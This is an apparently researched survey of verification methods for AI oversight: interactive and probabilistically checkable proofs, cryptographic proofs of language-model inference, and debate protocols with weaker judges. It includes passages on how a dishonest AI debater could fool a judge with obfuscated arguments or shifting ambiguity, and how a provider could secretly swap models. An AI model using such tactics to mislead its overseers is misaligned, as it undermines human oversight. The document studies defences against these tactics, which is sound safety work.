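ARC has since adopted a more concrete goal. *Low probability estimation* explains its current conjecture that anything one can estimate by running a network on random inputs can be estimated at least as well from the network's structure. Estimating from structure would be most useful for failures too rare to turn up in random tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that the explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm will use it instead of a person.

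*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this goal, but only for one class of networks with random, untrained weights. Trained networks are much harder. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of tiny trained networks as test cases. *AlgZoo*, 4o4 AI's summary of the announcement, reports that the largest model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and that even matching random tests on one with 432 would be a major breakthrough. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

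### Proving only the outputs

Gross doesn't expect useful short proofs about large models as companies deploy them. He told Filan that such proofs may be possible in high-stakes settings, if developers are willing to simplify a model until they can prove things about it. But if the aim is a guarantee, he thinks it makes far more sense to prove things about a model's outputs than about the model itself.

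Checking individual answers can be much easier than proving a network's accuracy. If a network gives 40 as the largest number in the list 12, 40, 7, 25, a checker only has to confirm that 40 is on the list and that nothing on the list is larger. This takes a few comparisons, doesn't involve the weights and leaves no gap of five percentage points. It would work equally well for a network that was wrong half the time, although the operator would then need another source of answers for half the lists. A proof that the network ran correctly would not replace this check, because a correctly run network can still give a wrong answer.

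For more complicated jobs, Gross suggested having a general model write a much smaller program for the critical task and then proving that program safe, much as Tegmark proposes. Filan objected that pilots still land aircraft and people still direct air traffic, apparently because nobody can write a program that does these jobs as well. The best system for such a job may be a messy one that nobody can verify. Gross agreed that this was plausible. One would then need an AI that can do the job and a system that can explain why that AI does it safely. He thought it might be possible to turn such an explanation into a proof.

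## Interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs, and proofs that a model was run correctly

The time a checker needs to read a whole formal proof grows with the proof's length. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have known ways to convince a checker without having it read the whole proof. The checker instead asks random questions and accepts a small, known chance of error.

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) repeats a textbook example with a colour-blind checker. The prover says that one of two wallets is red and the other green. The checker can't see a difference, so she puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, brings them out and asks which is red. Because the swap is hidden, a prover making a false claim can only guess, with at best an even chance of being right in each round and at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being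 right ten times in a row. After enough correct answers, the checker is almost certain that the wallets differ in colour, though she still can't see it.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a protocol in 1990 that does the same for large sums. Take the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₃

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of g at the eight inputs made of zeros and ones add up to 6. (They do. The term x₁x₂ is 1 for two of the inputs, and x₃ is 1 for four.)

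1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up over the other two variables and sends the result, s₁(x) = 2x + 2. The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 2 + 4 = 6. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 17, and computes s₁(17) = 36.
2. The prover now has to show that g adds up to 36 when x₁ is 17. It sends s₂(x) = 34x + 1. The checker confirms that 1 + 35 = 36, picks 40 and computes s₂(40) = 1,361, which is 48 modulo 101.
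3. With x₁ = 17 and x₂ = 40, the prover sends s₃(x) = x + 74. The checker confirms that 74 + 75 = 149, which is 48 modulo 101, then picks 90 and computes s₃(90) = 164, or 63.
4. The checker works out g(17, 40, 90) for itself. The answer is 680 + 90 = 770, which is also 63 modulo 101, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 7. The true first message adds up to 6, so the prover must send a different line, such as 3x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 5, which add up to 7. Two different lines agree in at most one point. Unless the checker picks that point, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round.

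| Round | True message | False message | Challenge | True value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 2 | 3x + 2 | 17 | 36 | 53 |
| 2 | 34x + 1 | 51x + 1 | 40 | 48 | 21 |
| 3 | x + 74 | 75x + 74 | 90 | 63 | 57 |

Each false message passes the checker's addition test. But at the end the checker computes g(17, 40, 90) = 63, while the prover's last message gives 57, so the checker rejects.

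In this example, the true and false lines meet at x = 0 in every round. If the checker had picked 0 in any round, the false claim would have turned into a true one, and the prover could have finished honestly. A prover can choose where the lines meet, but only before it sees the challenge, so its chance of escaping detection is at most 1/101 per round and 3/101 over the three rounds. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) gives this round-by-round argument for polynomials in general.

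For n variables the bound is nd/|F|, where d is the degree of the polynomial and |F| is the number of values a challenge can take. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of this bound. The polynomial g has total degree 2, which would make the bound 6/101. Its degree in each variable separately is 1, and using d = 1 gives the tighter bound 3/101. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) also measures degree in each variable separately.

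Eight numbers can be added directly, but with 64 variables the sum has about 1.8 × 10^19 terms. The checker still needs only 64 short messages and one evaluation of the polynomial. Working modulo 101 would give an error bound of 64/101, which is too high to be useful, so practical systems use far larger sets of challenges. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, uses a set of about 2^124 elements, which would reduce the error bound for those 64 rounds to 2^−118.

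### Interaction in place of a written proof

Sum-check can replace a safety proof. For a loop-free program, the condition "this input causes a violation" can be written as a polynomial, with 1 − x for NOT, xy for AND and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) for OR. At every 0/1 input the polynomial is 1 if the input causes a violation and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum over all inputs is the number of violations. The program is safe exactly when that sum is 0. Sum-check uses modular arithmetic, and the modulus has to exceed the number of inputs, because otherwise a large number of violations could wrap round to 0.

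The pigeonhole principle for three pigeons and two holes is a small test case. Its formula has six variables, each occurring in three of the nine clauses, so the polynomial has degree 3 in each variable. At most 64 assignments could satisfy the formula, so the modulus 101 is large enough, and the chance of error is at most 6 × 3/101 = 18/101. A larger prime can make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

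If NP differs from coNP, some safe loop-free programs have no short certificate of any kind, but a checker that can ask a prover random questions can still verify the safety of any safe loop-free program in polynomial time. Adi Shamir extended the method in the same year to everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Interactive proofs can't go further, so IP, the class of problems they can verify, equals PSPACE. A strong enough prover could therefore convince a polynomial-time checker even for Bournez's family of systems, where short certificates exist only if NP = PSPACE.

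All of this requires a great deal of computation from the prover. In the factory example of the pigeonhole principle, with 101 machines and 100 tokens, the formula has 10,100 variables. The messages would total about 1.3 gigabytes, which a checker can handle. But to compute the first message directly, the prover would have to add up 2^10099 terms for each value of the open variable. An ordinary program can write a proof of the same claim that uses definitions in something like 100 million steps. Interaction replaces the written proof with a computation that, for many claims, nobody could carry out.

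### Delegating a computation

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol for proving that a particular computation, on a particular input, gave a particular output. The prover's work is at most polynomial in the work of running the computation. The protocol suits computations that can be written as a circuit with few layers and a regular wiring pattern.

It relies on a way of making small errors easy to detect. Any table with 2^n entries has a *multilinear extension*, the only polynomial in n variables that has degree at most 1 in each and agrees with the table at the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. For example, the tables 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1 differ in one entry. Their extensions are 0 and x₁x₂, which agree modulo 101 at only 201 of the 10,201 possible points, so a checker that compares them at one random point finds the difference 98 per cent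 of the time. With a large enough modulus, this test is just as likely to catch a single wrong entry in a table with a billion entries.

The protocol starts at the output. Each value in a layer of the circuit is a sum over the gates in the layer below, so sum-check can turn a claim about a random point of the output layer's extension into a claim about a random point of the next layer's. This repeats until the claim is about the input, which the checker has. The checker's time grows with the input size and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the number of gates.

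Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns is a useful example because such products take up most of a language model's running time. The ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications. Each entry of the product is a sum of 4,096 = 2^12 terms, so twelve rounds of sum-check reduce a claim about the whole product to a claim about one value from each of the two original matrices. A checker that holds all three matrices has to read their 50 million entries once. According to Solberg, later versions of the general protocol also reduced the prover's work to an amount proportional to the computation.

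### Reading a few symbols of a proof

Instead of answering questions interactively, the prover can write down its answers to every possible question in advance, and the checker can look up a few at random. Two 1992 papers, one by Arora and Safra and one by Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy, proved the *PCP theorem* (for probabilistically checkable proof). Under this theorem, every true claim in NP has a proof of polynomial length, in a special format, that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, while any purported proof of a false claim fails at least half the time, so 100 independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 2^−100.

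"This statement has a proof in ZF of at most N symbols" is a claim of this kind, so the theorem covers formal proofs. László Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy had already shown in 1991 what this means for them. Given a formal proof P of length |P|, a program can rewrite it in time |P|^(1+ε), for any ε > 0 one chooses, and a checker can then verify the new text in time

(log |P|)^(O(1/ε)),

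that is, in time polylogarithmic in the length of the original. They imagined a single reliable PC supervising a herd of supercomputers that run powerful but untrustworthy software.

The checker doesn't have time to read even the whole statement, so the statement also has to be given in an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over the whole text. In a safety scheme, somebody trusted has to encode the specification, because the prover could encode a different one.

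A smaller ε keeps the rewritten proof short but raises the power of the logarithm in the checking time. For a proof of 10^12 symbols, the logarithm to base 2 is about 40. If the power were 4, checking would take around 2.6 million steps. If it were 8, checking would take 6.6 trillion steps, more than reading the original proof would take. A designer therefore can't tell from a polylogarithmic bound whether the method helps at any length that occurs in practice. Making such checks efficient took decades of further work.

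None of this shortens the search for the proof. The prover must find an ordinary formal proof before rewriting it, and the rewriting takes further computation. It can't skip the first step, because a text that passes the check with high probability exists only if an ordinary proof within the stated length does. Every lower bound on proof length therefore still applies to the prover. If a finite consistency statement needed a proof of 10^22 symbols, a rewritten version would spare the checker from reading them all, but the prover would still have to write them. Likewise, a prover restricted to resolution would still need exponentially long proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

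### Succinct arguments

A rewritten proof is too long to send, so in a method Joe Kilian described in 1992, the prover sends a short hash of it instead. The prover applies a cryptographic hash function to the pieces of the proof, then to pairs of the results, and so on, until one short value is left. After the prover sends that value, the checker names a few random positions, and the prover reveals the pieces there together with the hashes that connect them to that value. For a proof of 2^40 pieces, each revealed piece needs only 40 hashes. Silvio Micali later removed the need for interaction by replacing the checker's random choices with positions computed from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The result is a *succinct argument*, a certificate that anyone can check at any time.

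An "argument" gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. Sum-check holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, as a formal proof does. A succinct argument holds only against provers that can't break the hash function and can't make an enormous number of attempts. Solberg puts the error of Sable's interactive version at 2^−103 per attempt, so a prover that could compute 2^60 hashes would have at most about a 2^−43 chance of getting a false claim accepted. That is reassuring, but it depends on an assumption about the prover's abilities, and the scheme exists because the prover may be more capable than the people who designed the checker.

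### Proving what a language model computed

Most recent progress in succinct arguments for AI has been in proving that a model with certain weights produced a certain reply to a certain input. Without such a proof, a customer who pays for a large model can't tell whether the provider secretly used a smaller one.

Until recently, proving that a large model was run correctly seemed too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also estimates that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate is far too high, because it assumes 803 seconds for each token, while by Solberg's account zkLLM took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. A single pass over a finished text computes the model's prediction at every position, so one proof can cover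 a whole reply. Still, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) called such proofs infeasible for large models as late as February.

Two systems released in the autumn of 2026 changed this. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its overhead. Solberg's Sable followed the same month. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a smaller model, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model. Solberg gives zkGPT's proving time as 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor.

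| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time, one thread | Proving time ÷ running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | 50 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | 41 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | 17 |
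| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 21 s | 72–94 |

(A MiB is about 5 per cent more than a megabyte. The time for zkLLM covers one complete inference.)

Both new systems need only one GPU. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though some of that gain comes from a faster GPU, and zkLLM also hides the weights. The ratios in the last column depend heavily on the baseline. Sable's baseline is Solberg's own software for running the model. Against a fast commercial-style setup, the factor of 50 becomes about 90, close to FlashProve's. The factor of 17 is low mostly because Solberg's software generates text slowly with that model.

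The first difficulty in making such a proof is that a language model isn't quite a function. It normally runs on rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change with the order of the additions or the number of requests in a batch. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding. This version loses some accuracy. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On standard tests, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models stay within two percentage points of the originals, so the differences are mostly harmless, but the proof covers only the integer version. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove that replies from ordinary servers were computed correctly, without changing how the servers run. The main demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion parameters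 and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Modular arithmetic can also make a checker accept an invalid computation. Modulo 101, 60 + 60 = 19, so a checker that compared only remainders would approve two $60 payments from an account that holds $100. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and Solberg proves for every step that the true values are too small to wrap around.

Rounding and exponentials aren't polynomials, so the prover shows that each of their results appears in a table of permitted values. To do this, it compares two sums of fractions. Each looked-up value a adds 1/(Z − a) to the first sum, and each table entry adds its share to the second. A value missing from the table leaves a term in the first sum that nothing cancels. But the arithmetic is modulo p, so p copies of the same wrong value add up to p/(Z − a) = 0 and go undetected. A proof for 4,096 tokens requires 108 billion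 lookups, about fifty times p, so Sable divides them into 103 groups, each smaller than p.

A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices made in sampling, and the rule for when to stop. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the single most likely next token, and the checker cannot tell whether the server has cut a reply short. However, FlashProve hides the model's weights, while about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct them, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are public.

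Anyone who relies on the proof also has to trust the checker. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, and they wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody would have to compare them by hand.

Some methods need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the server commit to every intermediate value of a run, then reveal those on sampled paths through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44. But a sample of raw values can easily miss a single altered one, which encoding the values as polynomials is meant to prevent. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the cryptographic proof but makes a separate one for each layer, about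 6.9 kB long for small networks, so that many machines can work on them at once.

A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents in GPU time. At a million requests a day, the proofs would cost $64,000 a day, and checking them would keep about 218 processor cores busy. The proof is for people who have neither the model's weights nor a suitable GPU, since anyone with both could rerun the model in under two seconds.

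### A correct computation and a safe action

A million formal proofs at the Fermat project's average price would cost over a hundred times as much as a million proofs of inference, but the comparison is misleading because proofs of inference establish something else. They show that y = F(W, x), where W is the weights, x the input and y the output. They don't show that the output is safe. If a model tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, a proof that the model gave that answer is as valid as it would be for the right dose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could have attached a correct proof of inference to every command.

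The proof also doesn't cover whether the input is accurate or complete. A delivery robot's model may correctly compute "cross the yard" from a camera image that doesn't show a forklift in the yard.

Such proofs help with safety indirectly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes how an auditor could use them to confirm that a company is running the model that outside evaluators tested, and not a modified version to which their results no longer apply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that the proofs could expose an attacker who alters a model's replies on the way to the user, and could help verify that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. In each case, a person has to judge by other means whether the model is safe, and the proof confirms that the model they judged is the one in use.

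The function F can also be a safety check. A small chip in a drone might lack the memory or time to check a long formal proof, but it could check a succinct argument that a trusted proof checker had run on the proof and accepted it. The prover would have to produce the formal proof, run the checker on it and construct the argument, leaving very little computation for the chip.

### zkPi

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built a system of this kind for Lean, called *zkPi* (2024). It turns a Lean proof of a public statement into a short certificate that such a proof exists. The certificate is *zero-knowledge*, meaning that it reveals practically nothing else about the proof. The paper gives the example of a company that wants to show that a secret program is safe, when the proof itself would give away the source code.

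zkPi expresses Lean's rules as equations that a succinct argument can handle. Within four and a half minutes per theorem, it could prove that Lean's check succeeded for 57.9 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 per cent of those in Mathlib. So even for theorems that Lean checks routinely, proving that a check succeeded usually took too much computation. Proof systems for language models have become much faster since 2024, and some of the same techniques might help here. But those systems benefit from the regular structure of matrix multiplication, which a Lean proof lacks.

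Laufer and colleagues remark that a zkPi certificate for Fermat's last theorem would have fit in the margin of his book. Making the certificate would first require a Lean proof of the theorem, like Claude's, which has 13 million lines. Someone who has only the certificate also can't recheck the proof if a soundness error is found in Lean, and would need the prover to make a new certificate.

### Carlson's proposal

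Carlson proposes using interactive proofs directly to establish that AI systems are safe. Interactive proofs let a weak checker test a much stronger prover, whatever methods the prover uses, and Carlson sees them as a general solution to the problem of AI systems becoming more capable than their supervisors. Each generation of AI would prove its safety to the one before it.

To make behaviour testable, Carlson assigns a prime number to every component of a robot's control program. In the worked example, 31 stands for the question "Is task ethical?", and 2 and 3 stand for steps that organise the program's flow. The number of a path through the program is the product of its primes, so the path 2, 3, 3, 31 has the number 558. Since 31 divides 558, the checker can confirm that the path includes the ethical test.

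A checker can do that division by itself, so it doesn't need the prover's greater power. The product also doesn't record the order of the steps, so a robot that acts and then asks whether the task was ethical gets the same number as one that asks first. Carlson acknowledges that the order is lost and considers it irrelevant for deciding whether a number is prime, but it matters for safety. The factor 31 shows only that the ethical test ran. The representation doesn't show whether the test gives the right answer, which is the hard part.

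Carlson also suggests testing behaviours at random, by analogy with Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers. Rabin proved that at least three quarters of the possible test values expose any number that isn't prime, so the chance of error after k rounds is at most 1/4^k. No theorem guarantees that an unsafe AI misbehaves in three quarters of all situations. If it misbehaves in one situation in a million, 100 random tests will miss it 99.99 per cent of the time. Sum-check has a guarantee like Rabin's, since two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere, but behaviour as such has no comparable structure. Another of Carlson's methods, related to debate between AI systems, is to question several copies of an AI that can't communicate with each other, but copies with the same fault may well give the same wrong answer.

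The first listed requirement for any such proof is to identify the property to be proved. Carlson calls the paper's overall argument "weak since the field lacks a precise definition of 'safety'", and concedes that ethical axioms can't in general be stated precisely at present.

The most convincing application in the paper avoids this difficulty. It detects forgery by comparing an AI's control program with an approved copy, provided the programs read each input variable at most once along any path. The test converts both programs to polynomials. If the programs differ, evaluating the polynomials at a random point from a large enough set of numbers will reveal the difference with probability at least 2/3. Carlson has the prover evaluate the polynomials, so a dishonest prover could report two equal values, but the checker can evaluate them quickly itself. The test establishes only that the two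 programs behave identically, so if the approved copy is unsafe, every program that passes is unsafe too.

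## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

Sum-check works only on questions written as polynomials, and nobody can write "is this contract fair?" or "is this advice safe for this patient?" that way. For such questions, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* to give the prover an opponent. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

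"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The full case for either place would also cover beaches, weather and prices, but the judge now has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time.

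### Narrowing a count to one number

In a mathematical example from the same paper, Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The judge doesn't want to count them, so Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until the dispute has narrowed to a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
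|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |

At each step the judge only checks that the two halves add up to the total. A false total must have at least one false half, so Alice's error persists through the splits until it reaches the claim that 63 is prime. The judge sees that 63 = 7 × 9, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 18, she could have defended every half. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 64 rounds are enough for all the numbers below 2^64.

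Irving and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Let the judge be a procedure H that runs in polynomial time. If H answers a question q alone, it can handle the questions in P. If Alice may supply a certificate x, the judge can handle NP, because the answer is "yes" when some x makes H(q, x) accept. If Bob may then reply with y, the answer is "yes" when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, when Alice has a statement that survives every reply. With polynomially many turns, this reaches all of PSPACE, provided that both sides play optimally.

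A single prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true claim in PSPACE, but the method needs the code of the computation being checked. Human judgement has no such code, so a debater or judge can only ask a person for an answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs fail when a computation may consult such a black box. Debate still works because the judge needs an answer only to the last question in dispute.

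The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a question that a circuit of s gates can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs, which takes about log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2^40 gates (about a trillion), that is 43 bits. Any method requires the judge to read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. These figures count only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write about a trillion values, and the paper assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

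Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. Whether debate works in practice depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to experiment. Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier given only six pixels was right 59.4 per cent of the time without debate and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters competed to convince it.

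### Errors that neither debater can find

Bob wins the game about primes only if he knows which half Alice has miscounted. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happens when a debater doesn't know where the opponent's error is. Barnes and Christiano had people play both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics problems, and changed the rules whenever the dishonest side found a trick. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano added *cross-examination*, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know what has been said since it was saved.

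They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, their term for long arguments containing an error that neither debater can locate. A variant of one of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false. To say which, he would have to narrow down the factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. If he guesses, he is probably wrong, and even if he is right, Alice can divide that range into ten again.

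The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably isn't. Spot checks hardly help if only one step in a million is false.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat a debate, since Bob might convince the judge that finding factors is exceptionally hard. They worry more that they could build arguments like it for every physics question they studied. To build one, Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if her answer is wrong. She argues for the subclaim, assumes it and picks another. After many rounds, she has either arrived at something true or collected enough false premises to support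 a wrong answer, and she never needs to know which premises are false.

They conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only the conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may also make random choices. The holiday debate seemed powerful because a short exchange stood in for a huge tree of arguments. But if Bob can't find the errors in that tree, the short exchange is no evidence about the rest of it.

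### Writing out the whole argument

In the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, one debater, Alice, writes out an argument of T steps, each of which a person could check. Her opponent, Bob, names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater then needs on the order of T log T computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's time grows with the length of one question and the logarithm of T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

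This defeats the argument about RSA-2048. A person can't check the step "there is no factor in this range", so Alice would have to write out the divisions that rule out each possible factor, and there are far too many for anyone to write. Bob can find the error in any argument she can write out by going through the steps, which takes him about as long as it took her to write them.

Human judgements are rarely certain, and the protocol takes more resources when they are uncertain. For example, in a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice might exclude a study and claim that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

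Small errors in such estimates can add up, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. The argument is *K-Lipschitz* if changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by less than Kδ. The judge then needs on the order of K² human answers, and the honest debater needs on the order of K²T log T computation. The right side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can increase this probability.

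The saving can be large if K is small, but K can be large when an argument has many steps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one does, lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the probability that all of them hold to about 37 per cent. K is then around 1,000 and K² is around a million, so the judge would do better to check all 1,000 steps. A constant number of judgements can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples. Tighter constants may be possible, and a Lean proof of the theorem already uses different ones.

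T plays much the same role here as proof length does for a formal proof. The judge doesn't have to work through a long argument, but the debaters do. The theorem for solutions that Alice has to find herself also doesn't count the computation needed to find them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a very capable system may reach a correct conclusion quickly even though every version of the argument that people could check is too long to write. Their protocol doesn't help in that case.

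### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to short debates but makes Bob's job easier by no longer requiring him to find the error.

1. Alice, the prover, supports her claim with q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, where she can say that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
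4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns points if Bob's probabilities in one round don't fit those in the previous round or the person's final verdict, but only if she correctly said whether they were too high or too low. In the RSA example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks is most likely empty. Bob's estimate is then off by only 0.1, and one round later by about 0.01, so her obfuscated argument earns her almost nothing.

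The theorem has two halves. The first is about safety. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation and who keeps her average reward low if she often gives wrong answers. With inputs of length n, d rounds and a tolerated error of η, one debate costs on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²

calls to systems like Alice. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten subclaims, so on this bound Alice would have to split each claim into very few parts. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find this Bob. It constructs him with a training procedure that would need to know the right answers, and leaves it to ordinary training to find an estimator as good.

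The second half is about usefulness, and it assumes that an honest Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and that her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, so that at least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If ten of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear. Since 1 = 4 × 1/4, this argument has ρ = 4.

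An argument that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, the worst possible value, and a dishonest Bob can exploit this. If all ten steps of a proof are true, he can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false and wrongly claim that the conclusion is false. Each estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so an honest Alice has no large error to point to. The protocol can't distinguish this from the honest Bob's answer to the RSA argument, so it rejects both.

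Stability also determines how many debates training needs. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds (d = 6), the full argument has a million final claims. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards become informative. That is 64 debates for ρ = 2, about 4,000 for ρ = 4, and a million for ρ = 10, at which point debate saves no work over checking every final claim.

| Protocol | Who does the long work | Human judgements | Main condition |
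|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Both debaters, without limit | A polynomial-time judge | Optimal play |
| Doubly-efficient, certain judgements | The debaters, about T log T | A constant number | Alice can write out all T steps |
| Doubly-efficient, uncertain judgements | The debaters, about K²T log T | About K² | K well below √T |
| Prover-estimator | Mostly Bob, by the formula above | One at the end of each debate | A stable argument |

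Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply formal proofs in Lean for mathematical arguments, which are typically unstable, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. An error in their own paper supports using Lean. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim. The last three authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

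### Experiments with people and models as judges

All these theorems assume that the judge usually gets the last question right. Recent experiments test this assumption with real judges, in debates short enough for the judges to read in full.

In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and another copy argued for a false one. The judges were people without expertise in the subject, and about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about it. The judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent of the time after it. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent. In the comparison condition, called consultancy,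 one system argued without an opponent, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). The improvement therefore seems to depend on having an opponent.

AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues found no comparable benefit for AI judges in most of their settings.

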